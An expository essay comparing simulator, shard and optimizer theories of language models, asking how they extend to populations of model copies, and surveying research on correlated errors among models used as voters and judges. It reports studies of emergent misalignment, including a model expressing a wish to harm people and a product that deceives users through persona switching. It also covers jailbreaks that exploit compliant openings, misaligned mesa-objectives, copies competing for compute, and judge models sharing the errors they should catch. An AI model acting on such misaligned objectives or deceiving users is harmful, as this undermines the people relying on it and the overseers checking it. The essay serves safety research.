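# Populations of language models and the limits of theories about a single model

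## Simulator, shard and optimizer accounts, and what changes when there are many instances

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants and coding agents run on such models. Researchers in AI safety have proposed several theories of what a trained language model is and how it might go wrong, and most of these theories are about a single model in isolation. But developers run thousands of copies of the same model at once. The copies divide up tasks, review each other's work and post messages that other models read. A group like that can settle on answers or habits that no member would have produced alone, so it is unclear how much a theory of one model explains about the group.

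Three theories come up often. The simulator account treats a language model as a predictor that produces characters fitting the text so far. According to the shard account, training leaves a network with many separate influences on its decisions, each active in certain contexts. The optimizer account starts from the possibility that a trained network itself searches for actions that serve some internal objective. All three date from 2019 to 2022 and were developed with a single trained network in mind.

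### Weights, contexts, instances and populations

A model consists of a fixed architecture and a very large set of numbers, the *weights*. Developers set the weights by training. In pre-training, they feed the network books, web pages, code and forum threads, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights so that the network gives more probability to the word that came next. In post-training, which mostly uses dialogues between a user and an assistant, the algorithm makes the kinds of reply the developers prefer more likely. After that, the weights normally don't change.

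The *context* changes from moment to moment. It is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output, including the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the results that tools return and whatever the model has written so far. The model turns the context into probabilities for the next word or word fragment. The surrounding software picks one at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the context, and the cycle repeats. Because of this random choice, the same context can give different outputs when run twice.

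An *instance* is one running session of a model, with its own context. Instances that run on identical weights are *copies*. Copies differ only in the contents of their contexts and the results of random sampling. Two fresh copies with the same instructions have identical histories, which is not true even of identical twins. If copy A works out something that copy B could use, B can get it without retraining only if A's output is added to B's context as text. The lesson is then lost when B's session ends, unless it has been saved to a file.

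A *population* is a set of instances, of one model or several, whose joint behaviour someone wants to explain. A thousand copies that each serve a different customer and never receive each other's output are a population only in a weak sense, because a researcher could study them one at a time and add up the results. This method fails when the joint behaviour also depends on an *interaction rule*, which specifies which instances receive which outputs, in what order, and what each instance keeps in memory. An *isolated test* evaluates one instance with no others present, so it leaves out the interaction rule.

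### The simulator account and the persona selection model

Before large language models existed, writers on AI safety sorted hypothetical advanced systems into agents that pursue a goal, oracles that answer questions, genies that carry out orders, and tools. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, fitted none of these types well. It wrote text that pursued goals but showed no sign of holding a goal itself. Under one prompt it would write a smuggler's plan for crossing a border, and under the next it would write the customs officer's plan for catching him.

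The simulator account, which took shape in 2022, deals with this by separating a rule from the things that run under it. The usual analogy is physics. A student taking an exam is a configuration that evolves according to physical laws. If the student fails, we attribute the failure to the student rather than the laws, since another configuration under the same laws might pass. On this view, the trained network corresponds to the laws, and beliefs or goals belong to the characters, narrators and assistants in its output, which are called *simulacra*. The network simulates all of them, including characters with opposed aims in the same scene, and it stops simulating a character when the scene ends.

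The case for this view rests mainly on how pre-training works. During pre-training, the network only assigns probabilities to the next word of an existing document, and the algorithm scores them. The network's output never comes back to it as input, so no consequence of an output is ever rewarded. An agent that wanted to predict well would be expected to steer conversations towards predictable text, try to improve itself and resist interruption, but pre-training rewards none of this. The data also come from people with incompatible aims, and many words in them (the year in a timestamp, say) serve nobody's aim, so a single goal would summarize the data badly. And where the next word is uncertain, the scoring rule favours spreading probability over several candidates, while an agent pursuing goals has no general reason to act more randomly when it knows less.

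It follows that a predictor can simulate agents with any objective and any level of skill up to its own limit. This thesis explains why GPT-3 users kept finding that a new prompt brought out abilities that earlier tests had scored as absent. A test measures one simulated character, and the network might simulate a better test-taker under other instructions.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. It rests on an argument from the training objective and a great deal of hands-on use, with no controlled experiments, and the argument strictly covers only models trained on prediction alone. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the idea to present-day assistants and adds experimental support. Marks, Lindsey and Olah all work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They claim that a network learns to simulate many personas during pre-training, that post-training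 then draws out and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant, and that this persona's traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. They do not claim that the idea is original.

Their best evidence concerns odd generalization. Betley and colleagues (2025), whom Marks and colleagues cite, trained a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code, and the model then expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This makes sense if each training example is also evidence about the Assistant's character, since people who plant vulnerabilities tend to have other unpleasant traits. It is hard to explain if training only teaches a habit of writing bad code. The persona reading also implies that the broad misbehaviour should not appear when the user in the training prompts openly asks for insecure code, because the same replies then show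 only obedience, and in that case it does not appear. The reading also fits evidence from inside GPT-4o, where Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of internal activity that strongly controlled the effect and was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents.

Other observations are harder to reconcile with the view that the model is a neutral predictor. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to decide between a pleasant task and a repugnant one, and had the model continue the user's words. It continued with the result that led to the pleasant task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. The bias towards the preferred task persisted across fifty variants, whereas the same model before post-training gave the two results near-even odds. A neutral predictor would not favour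 the result that led to the pleasant task, so the Assistant's preferences had partly shaped text that was supposed to be the user's.

Marks and colleagues lay out a range of views on how much of a model's behaviour the persona accounts for, without choosing one. At one end, the network resembles an operating system on which characters run, with no aims of its own. At the other, it resembles a *shoggoth*, a monster from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. In between, a simple routing mechanism might select personas. In their example, the persona Alice knows about events up to 2025, while the knowledge of a second persona, Bob, stops in 2020. If developers train the model to answer knowledgeably in general but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, the network could learn to answer as Alice and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The product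 as a whole would then deceive the user, although neither character lies.

In every version the unit is one predictor. The persona selection model adds one favoured character to it.

### The shard account

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner originally developed shard theory to explain human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, defines values as influences on decision-making that are formed by reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. In its example, a friend smiles, the reward centre of the person's brain responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. After enough of these events, the person has a friendship shard, which pushes them towards similar plans in similar situations.

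Proponents describe shards as bidding for plans. When a child with a juice shard sees a cupboard that has held juice before, the shard bids for plans that the child expects to end in juice. Other shards bid for other plans or against this one, and the combined bids determine what the child does. No shard needs to represent the child's overall welfare.

*Shard Theory*, an overview that came out of the SERI MATS training programme for alignment researchers, widens the subject to reinforcement learners in general, including artificial ones. It aims to find systematic relations between a learner's reinforcement schedule and the values it ends up with. Applied to a language model, the idea is roughly that post-training rewards courtesy in one kind of dialogue, caution in another and passing tests in a third, and the network ends up with a loose collection of tendencies, each tied to cues from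 the setting that produced it. This explains why a model can be scrupulous in one context and careless in the next without any hidden plan. On this account, reward determines which tendencies grow, but the network need not represent reward at all, let alone seek it.

Most of the support for the shard account comes from research on brains. Lampreys, which are jawless fish, have a brain structure that holds every movement in check while other regions send it competing signals for feeding, mating or flight, and it releases whichever action has the strongest signal. This closely resembles bidding between shards, but it shows little about networks that learned from text. Critics have also asked how to find a shard in a network, including how many neurons it takes up, whether its membership changes, and how to tell one shard from two. Without answers, the theory can fit almost any inconsistent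 behaviour after the fact. Another criticism is that the balance between shards may not be stable. As a system grows more capable and more reflective, a shard that can plan ahead might gain influence over the others, until a single goal or a small coalition of goals controls the system. The shard account would then describe current models fairly well but not later ones.

Its unit is one network. The shards are many, but they share one set of weights and produce one decision at a time.

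### The optimizer account

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition of an *optimizer*: a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap usefully keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Whether a network is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal workings, and behaviour alone cannot establish it.

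Training is a search over possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the *base optimizer* and its scoring rule the *base objective*. If the trained network also runs a search, it is a *mesa-optimizer* (*mesa* is Greek for "below"), and whatever it searches for is its *mesa-objective*. Nothing guarantees that the two objectives match. In their example, developers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things receive identical rewards throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent that seeks red things uses the skills it learned in training to reach those objects instead of the doors.

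Why would training produce a searcher at all, when it could produce a set of good habits? Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model. Let an environment contain $M$ situations that each need a different policy, and let training have a total budget of $P$ bits of optimization power, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. A network that can do $x$ bits of search by itself, at the time of acting, costs $f(x)$ bits to build. The rest of the budget goes into habits and spreads thinly over all the situations, so that each situation receives

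$$\frac{P - f(x)}{M} + x .$$

Training favours the $x$ that makes this sum largest. If $f$ is smooth and rises ever more steeply, and the budget is large enough, the best $x$ satisfies $f'(x) = M$. Adding search ability raises the total until one more bit of it would take $M$ bits to build. For example, suppose $f(x) = x^2$ and $P = 10{,}000$. With 10 situations, the best choice is $x = 5$, which raises the total per situation from 1,000 to 1,002.5, a gain of 0.25%. With 100 situations, the best choice is $x = 50$, which raises it from 100 to 125, a gain of 25%. Varied environments favour search because a search applies in full to every situation.

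Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes questionable simplifications, and they chose to rely on theoretical arguments rather than examples. They expected learned optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and they note that it would be hard to tell whether a given network is an optimizer without a general, precise definition of one. Their account is therefore conditional. If a network searches, a certain kind of failure becomes possible. One of their arguments brings this account close to the simulator account. Humans plan, so predicting their text well may require machinery for planning, which a network could reuse to choose its own outputs. The same network might then be a simulator in most contexts and an optimizer in some.

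"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines a mesa-optimizer as the whole network running an optimization algorithm, not a smaller agent that has emerged inside it. This matters for populations because the unit of analysis is one objective in one network.

### Why many characters or many shards are not yet a population

The simulator and shard accounts don't necessarily explain how groups of models behave, even though both describe many characters or parts within one model. For example, a predictor can write a committee meeting with five distinct members, but that may not show how five instances would behave on a committee.

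Consider how that meeting comes about inside one context. Let $\pi(a \mid h)$ be the model's *policy*, the probability that it produces output $a$ given everything in its context $h$. A transcript $y_1, \dots, y_T$ that starts from the prompt $h_0$ then has the probability

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid h_0) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid h_0, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This formula has a single history, and every line of every character depends on all of it. If the text reveals that the treasurer is secretly bankrupt, the predictor has the bankruptcy in its context when it produces the chairman's next line, even if a good predictor has the chairman speak as though he didn't know about it. The characters cannot act at the same time, none of them can miss a message that the others received, and they all stop when the session ends.

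Each instance has its own history. A copy acting as treasurer can have a file that never enters the context of the copy acting as chairman, so the chairman actually lacks that information. Both can act before either has seen what the other did. One instance can crash, run out of memory or receive altered instructions while the rest keep running.

The distinction vanishes if the committee consists of copies that speak strictly in turn, all see the full transcript in the same format, and have no private instructions. Every factor in the product above is then unchanged, so five instances produce exactly the same distribution of transcripts as one instance writing all five parts. Real deployments tend to break this symmetry early. For instance, chat formats usually mark an instance's own words as the assistant's and everyone else's as the user's or a tool's, so even a shared transcript looks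 different to each instance.

Shards are even further from being a population. They share one context and one output, and no shard can send another a message that goes unread. Training strengthened or weakened all of them together, in one set of weights. Running a hundred copies of the model gives the same collection of shards a hundred contexts to respond to, but adds no new shards.

### A policy and a population outcome

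All three accounts are, in the end, theories about $\pi$. They give reasons why a network should assign high probability to some outputs and low probability to others, in one context or another. A population needs more notation. Let there be $N$ instances, and let instance $i$ at step $t$ have the context $h_i^t$ and draw its output from its own policy:

$$a_i^t \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid h_i^t), \qquad h_i^{t+1} = R_i(h_i^t;\ a_1^t, \dots, a_N^t).$$

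Here $R$ is the interaction rule. It fixes which of the outputs enter the context of instance $i$, in what form, and how much of the old context survives. With $h^0$ for the starting state (the initial instructions, files and messages of all the instances), the probability of any joint outcome has the form

$$P(\text{outcome}) = F(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N;\ N,\ R,\ h^0).$$

For copies all the $\pi_i$ are the same function $\pi$, which simplifies the first argument and leaves the others as they were.

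An invented example shows how much the other arguments can matter. Suppose a model must choose between answers A and B, and A is right. With no other answers in its context, it picks A with probability 0.6. If it sees peers' answers, it repeats the most recent one. If 101 copies answer privately and a program counts the votes, A wins about 98% of the time. If they answer in sequence and each sees the previous answer, they all agree with the first copy, so the group is right 60% of the time. If somebody has planted a B in the first copy's context, the chain gives B every time. Reducing the group to 3 copies lowers the vote's accuracy to about 65% but leaves the chain's at 60% when no answer is planted. Testing one copy in isolation would give 60% in all these cases.

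That test omitted two things. First, it never put the model in a context that contained peers' answers, so it never measured the part of the policy that causes the damage. A theory of a single model could in principle close this gap, because a complete theory of $\pi$ would cover contexts with peers in them. Second, the test left out $N$, $R$ and $h^0$. Without them, even somebody who knew $\pi$ for every possible context could not tell whether this group would be right 98% of the time or never. These terms become trivial only when the interaction rule passes nothing between instances. The joint probability is then the product of the separate $\pi(a_i \mid h_i)$, and combining the results of isolated tests is legitimate, provided that the contexts in the tests resemble those in use.

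### What each account suggests about several instances

The simulator, shard and optimizer accounts make no firm predictions about groups, but each suggests a tentative one for when a model's context includes other models. The predictions below are inferred from the accounts' definitions.

On the simulator account, a message from another instance is more text to continue. The next output depends on what kind of document the transcript resembles and who would plausibly speak next in it. A thread that starts to read like a conspiracy should therefore produce conspiratorial replies, even if no instance began with that aim, just as a thread that reads like a careful code review should produce careful ones. Openings should matter a lot. Marks and colleagues explain that a common way around safety training works because a reply that begins compliantly will most likely continue that way. In a group,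 one instance can write the compliant opening and the others can continue it. On the persona selection model, copies of an assistant all begin as the same well-mannered character, but conversation can shift that character. Marks and colleagues cite a finding by Lu and colleagues (2025) that certain conversations, such as emotional ones, move a model's internal activity away from the region that corresponds to the Assistant, and that its behaviour changes to match. That finding does not establish whether messages from other instances have the same effect.

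The simulator account doesn't imply any special bond between copies. How an instance treats its copies should depend on which stories about copies it can draw on, and there are few. Marks and colleagues list the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself among the traits that rarely appear in fiction, and they suggest that developers deliberately add characters with such traits to the training data. Until developers do this, the persona selection model leaves fairly open how an Assistant would behave among its copies.

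On the shard account, peers are a context that activates some of a model's learned influences, or shards, and leaves others dormant. Post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues with a user, so the available shards are the ones those dialogues trained, including a pull towards helping and perhaps one towards agreeing with whoever sounds sure. A peer's message should activate these shards if it arrives in the user's slot, but the same words might not if they arrive as a tool's output. Formatting should therefore have a surprisingly large effect, and group settings should bring out tendencies that isolated tests never activated. Because copies have identical shards, a message that triggers a tendency in one will tend to trigger it in every copy that reads it in a similar context, which can produce sudden, uniform shifts in behaviour. The account doesn't specify how strong each shard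 is, so it can't predict whether a pull towards agreement or one towards accuracy will be stronger when they conflict.

On the optimizer account, whether copies of a model have reason to compete depends on whether their objective refers to "this instance". Copies have the same mesa-objective in the sense that its code is the same. If that code scores states of the world ("the program passes its tests"), all copies rank all outcomes alike, and a copy should give up its own resources, or its own continued running, whenever that helps. If the code scores something about the copy running it ("the answer *I* submit is the one they choose"), it refers to a different thing in each copy, and the copies may compete. For example, suppose two copies can each share a computing budget or grab it. The table gives the work that each completes.

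| | The other copy shares | The other copy grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **This copy shares** | 3 for this copy, 3 for the other | 0 for this copy, 4 for the other |
| **This copy grabs** | 4 for this copy, 0 for the other | 1 for this copy, 1 for the other |

A copy that cares about the total should share whatever the other does, because sharing makes the total 6 rather than 4 if the other shares, and 4 rather than 2 if the other grabs. A copy that cares about its own work should grab, because grabbing gets it 4 rather than 3 in the first case and 1 rather than 0 in the second. But because both copies run the same weights, in symmetrical contexts each may reason that the other will probably make the same decision. It then compares the 3 it gets if both share with the 1 it gets if both grab, and may share for selfish reasons. How far this reasoning holds depends on how alike the contexts are. Copies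 with a common objective can still coordinate badly. Two copies trying to make the same tests pass can both work on the same bug because neither knows what the other is doing.

The red-door example suggests that training on one instance at a time cannot determine which kind of objective a model learns. As long as only one instance works on each task, "the task gets done" and "I get the task done" receive the same reward, just as doors and red things did. The two objectives lead to different behavior only when a second instance appears, typically after training.

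The three accounts will often predict the same group behaviour. If a group of copies all adopt the first speaker's answer, they could be continuing a document, responding to a trained pull towards agreement, or pooling information to serve a shared goal. A more promising way to separate the accounts is to vary the label on a message ("this comes from a copy of you" against "this comes from another company's model") in a task where the helper has to give something up, and to repeat the test across many framings of that task. Changing the actual sender while keeping the words and label the same would not help, because a policy depends only on the context, which would be identical. An optimizer with an impersonal goal works out the best action afresh in each setting, so its willingness to help copies should persist when the framing changes, provided that it believes the label. If the simulator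 account is right, help should vary with the genre of the transcript. If the shard account is right, help should be strongest in settings that resemble post-training and weaken as the resemblance does.

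## Different models that make the same mistakes

Correlated errors are the simplest case, because the models involved never interact. Suppose five models from five companies answer the same questions and a program takes the majority. On any one question their answers are independent draws. Across many questions, the vote may still do little better than one model, because all five policies may give high probability to the same wrong answer on the same questions. If question $q$ comes up with probability $P(q)$, then

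$$P(a_1,\dots,a_5)=\sum_q P(q)\prod_{i=1}^{5}\pi_i(a_i\mid q).$$

Even if the models answer each question independently, their errors can be correlated across questions. To predict the models' vote from tests of each model alone, a tester therefore needs every model's answer to every question, not just their average scores.

### How correlation weakens a vote

Let each of five voters be right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are right is

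$$\binom{5}{3}0.8^3\,0.2^2+\binom{5}{4}0.8^4\,0.2+0.8^5=0.942.$$

If five voters are each right 80% of the time and always give the same answer, their majority is also right 80% of the time. If they share one answer half the time and answer independently the other half, the majority is right $0.5\times 0.80+0.5\times 0.942=87.1\%$ of the time, which is half the gain that five fully independent voters would give. Even the majority of a million such voters would be right only 90% of the time, because on the shared half they still count as one voter.

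A standard summary is the *effective number of voters*,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r},$$

where $r$ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. It gives the number of independent voters whose average would fluctuate as much as the average of these $n$ voters. In the half-shared example $r=0.5$, so five voters count as 1.67, and no number of them can count as more than $1/r=2$.

The formula can mislead because it uses only correlations between pairs of models. Groups with the same accuracies and pairwise correlations can still differ in how often the majority is right. For example, three models might each be wrong on half the questions, with no correlation between any two. If each model is wrong alone on a different quarter of the questions and all three are wrong on the remaining quarter, the majority is right 75% of the time. If instead each pair is wrong together on a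 different quarter and no model is wrong on the rest, the majority is right 25% of the time.

### Why accurate models agree, and how to correct for it

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions, however their errors are related. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions, compared with 25% for two independent models with 50% accuracy. Raw agreement therefore rises as models improve, even when their errors are independent.

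Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. Their measure, called CAPA, is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models would pick the same option if each chose according to the probabilities it assigns. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same figure for two imaginary, unrelated models that put as much probability on the right option as the real models do and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. When $\kappa$ is 0, the real models agree no more often than the imaginary ones. For example, if two models agree on 90% of four-option questions and both are 90% accurate, $c_{\text{exp}}=0.81+0.01/3=0.813$ and $\kappa$ is about 0.46. If both are 50% accurate with the same rate of agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}=0.333$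 and $\kappa$ is 0.85.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of their shared errors, although neither company has publicly stated a direct relationship between them.

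More accurate models share more of their errors. In the HELM regression by Kim and colleagues, having the same developer adds about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement on errors, while making both models one standard deviation more accurate adds about 13.5. On the Hugging Face data, accuracy has a smaller effect than a shared developer or architecture, adding 5 points compared with 6.6 and 7.6. Goel and colleagues also found that errors tend to be more similar among more accurate models, in a study of 130 models that compared each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers.

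This trend has a less worrying explanation. Accurate models get few easy questions wrong, so their mistakes are mostly on hard ones. When the answer key is wrong, good models will also give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which counts against difficulty as the main cause but doesn't rule out faulty answer keys.

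### Judges that favour similar models

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. Goel and colleagues show that choosing a judge from a different company is not enough to avoid favouritism. They had 9 judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key, and measured how similar each judge was to each model on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since better models also resemble good judges more. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations for individual judges were between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice test (51% against 41%).

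A judge model with no answer key must rely on the answer it would give, so it accepts the mistakes it would have made itself. It can do this without recognising the other model or favouring anything about it. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrate stronger ones, whose correct answers they mark as wrong. This is a problem for any safety scheme in which one model checks another, because the checker is most likely to share the errors that most need catching.

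Shared judgments can affect people too. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market where each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews ($0.75^{20}$). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interviews. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates, so shared error doesn't explain the whole gap.

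### Measurements from 2026

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and its answers were checked against the majority view of 100 people. As a panel, the models were right on 72.0% of items, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. Simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes would have reached 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if they voted independently. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

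Other tasks give similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had GPT, Claude and Grok models choose the better of two replies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The last effective number in the table comes from applying the formula to the published correlation.

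| Task | Voters | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Better of two replies (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Numerical estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 30 | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| Forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But the correlation between two developers' models can vary widely. Claude and Gemini had an error correlation of 0.74 in those forecasts and 0.60 on Kohli's sentences, but *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found 0.12 between them over 62 questions. The model versions differed as well as the tasks, and 62 questions is a small sample. Still, a correlation measured on one task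 may not hold on another.

The largest of these measurements covers a whole pool of models rather than pairs. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) ran 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems. Neither voting nor a program that picks one model's answer can solve those problems. The pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%, so something seems to affect the whole pool at once, as in the three-model example above. However, the 5.2% is only 17 of 330 problems, and mistakes in the answer key could account for some of them.

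### Shared weaknesses or hard questions

Models may make some of the same mistakes simply because some questions are hard, just as two students who never met may both fail the hardest question in an exam. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data of Kim and colleagues with a baseline from educational testing that gives each question its own difficulty. Most of the excess correlation on HELM disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

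But the baseline has to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a weakness, it treats the questions they get wrong as hard. When Jo and colleagues fitted the baseline to OpenAI's models alone, those models appeared almost unrelated. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as they added other developers' models. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

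The reason models make the same mistakes doesn't matter for a vote, since the majority fails on any question that most voters miss. It does matter for understanding the causes, and Kohli's data include a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on models, which is how much the 100 people disagreed. That measure explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with finer categories. Panels of human annotators also had an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models, although Kohli's estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. Many of these questions therefore seem to be hard for language models in particular.

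### Similar answers where none is wrong

Models may also respond similarly to questions that have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between embeddings on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. Different models' answers to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river.

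Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests set too low a baseline for similarity, and Jiang and colleagues themselves call them only a reference for the scale. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. In the original data, same-request pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Same-request pairs in general exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains against this higher baseline.

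Neither team has human answers to the same requests, so it is unclear how much of this is unique to models. The river is an ancient human metaphor, and many people might well choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

### Possible causes

The most direct evidence points to shared architecture and shared base models, but these explain only part of the correlation. Besides the 7.6 points in the Hugging Face regression, there is a study of 17 models that answer questions about images. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that their errors had a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. But Kohli's same-family pairs were only 0.05 more correlated than the others, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. The small models that made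 numerical estimates showed no clear family effect. Goel and colleagues add that using Mamba, an architecture quite unlike the usual transformer, may not be enough to make a model's errors different.

Shared training data could explain why models from different companies are nearly as similar as models from the same company. Developers train on much of the same public text, and as their models fit that text better, the models should reproduce the same misconceptions. The evidence is circumstantial because developers rarely publish their data. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data pipelines and synthetic text as possible causes but don't test them.

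Similar post-training has more support as a cause of narrow output. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews earlier work and names it as the most consistently identified cause. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024), from the same line of research, is subtitled "Alignment reduces language models' conceptual diversity". Goel and colleagues also found that the link between accuracy and shared mistakes is stronger in instruction-trained models. However, post-training could make each model more repetitive without making different models more alike. That would happen only if developers also rewarded similar things. Some of the similarity may also predate post-training, since *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) sets out to trace it to base models.

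Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output, would copy mistakes directly and can also pass on other traits. It is a plausible explanation for the 99.9% agreement on errors between the Google and Writer models, but we can't tell from the agreement alone which company copied what, or whether both used a common source. None of these studies changed one cause while holding the others fixed. As Goel and colleagues point out, that would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

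### Whether mixing models or prompts helps

The usual reply is that a well-designed panel should be diverse. Running one model several times is the weakest form of diversity. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 accept-or-reject votes from 28 models. They estimated *latent* correlations, which are correlations between the hidden scores they assume lie behind the votes. The median latent correlation between repeated runs of one model was 1.00, and taking the majority of three runs gained almost nothing. Repetition averages out random variation between runs but doesn't change the model's typical answer to each question.

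Open-weight models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.6. In a simplified model by Li and Hai, the accuracy of a majority vote with unlimited voters is $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{\rho}\big)$, where $p$ is each voter's accuracy, $\rho$ is the latent correlation and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p=0.8$ and $\rho=0.6$, this gives about 86%. Mixing families therefore helps, but much less than it would if the models' errors were independent.

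Rewording the task, reversing the label order and making sampling more random barely changed the effective number for Kohli's panel, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94, and keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families gave 1.93. Excluding one unstable method, better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

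Prompts have more effect when requests are open-ended. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, one measure of the spread of the embeddings more than tripled. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance, so much of the added variety may be in the wording.

Adding weaker models to make a panel more diverse can also lower its accuracy. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, leading models and open-weight models shared fewer errors across the two groups than within them, yet a mixed panel scored 91.5%, below the 93.3% of GPT, Claude and Grok together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that 15 models voting together reached 84.3%, while the best of them reached 90.5% alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong they picked the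 same wrong option 87% of the time, so voting could not correct their errors.

Mixing models works best when they are similar in quality but fail on different questions. In Chen's tests, a diverse group beat repeated runs of one model when quality was matched. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) trained a program to combine 15 models. The program gave more weight to models with unusual errors, while a model's own accuracy hardly predicted its weight. A company's name is a poor guide to which models fail on different questions, so someone has to measure their errors on the task in question.

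### What the three accounts say about shared errors

None of the accounts covers how closely one developer's training resembles another's. With that information added, the simulator account explains shared mistakes fairly well. Predictors that learn from much the same text should approach the same probabilities, including those for common misconceptions, which would explain why separately trained models share errors and why better ones share more. Under the persona selection model, developers may also all be drawing out a similar Assistant. But a good predictor should also reproduce the variety of human answers. If people's answers to the same requests turn out to vary more than models' answers, the simulator account will need post-training to explain the difference. One experiment suggested by the simulator account is to give each model in a panel a different character. Kohli varied the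 wording of the task but not the character, and suggests that personas might change the correlations.

The shard account would trace shared errors to similar rewards. Two developers who reward confident, agreeable answers should get models with similar tendencies, even if the models' architectures differ. This fits the stronger trend in instruction-trained models. It fits less well with the stability of Kohli's results, because tendencies tied to particular cues should shift when the wording or order of the labels changes. An advocate could reply that these changes were too small to activate different shards, but no one can check this without knowing the shards in advance.

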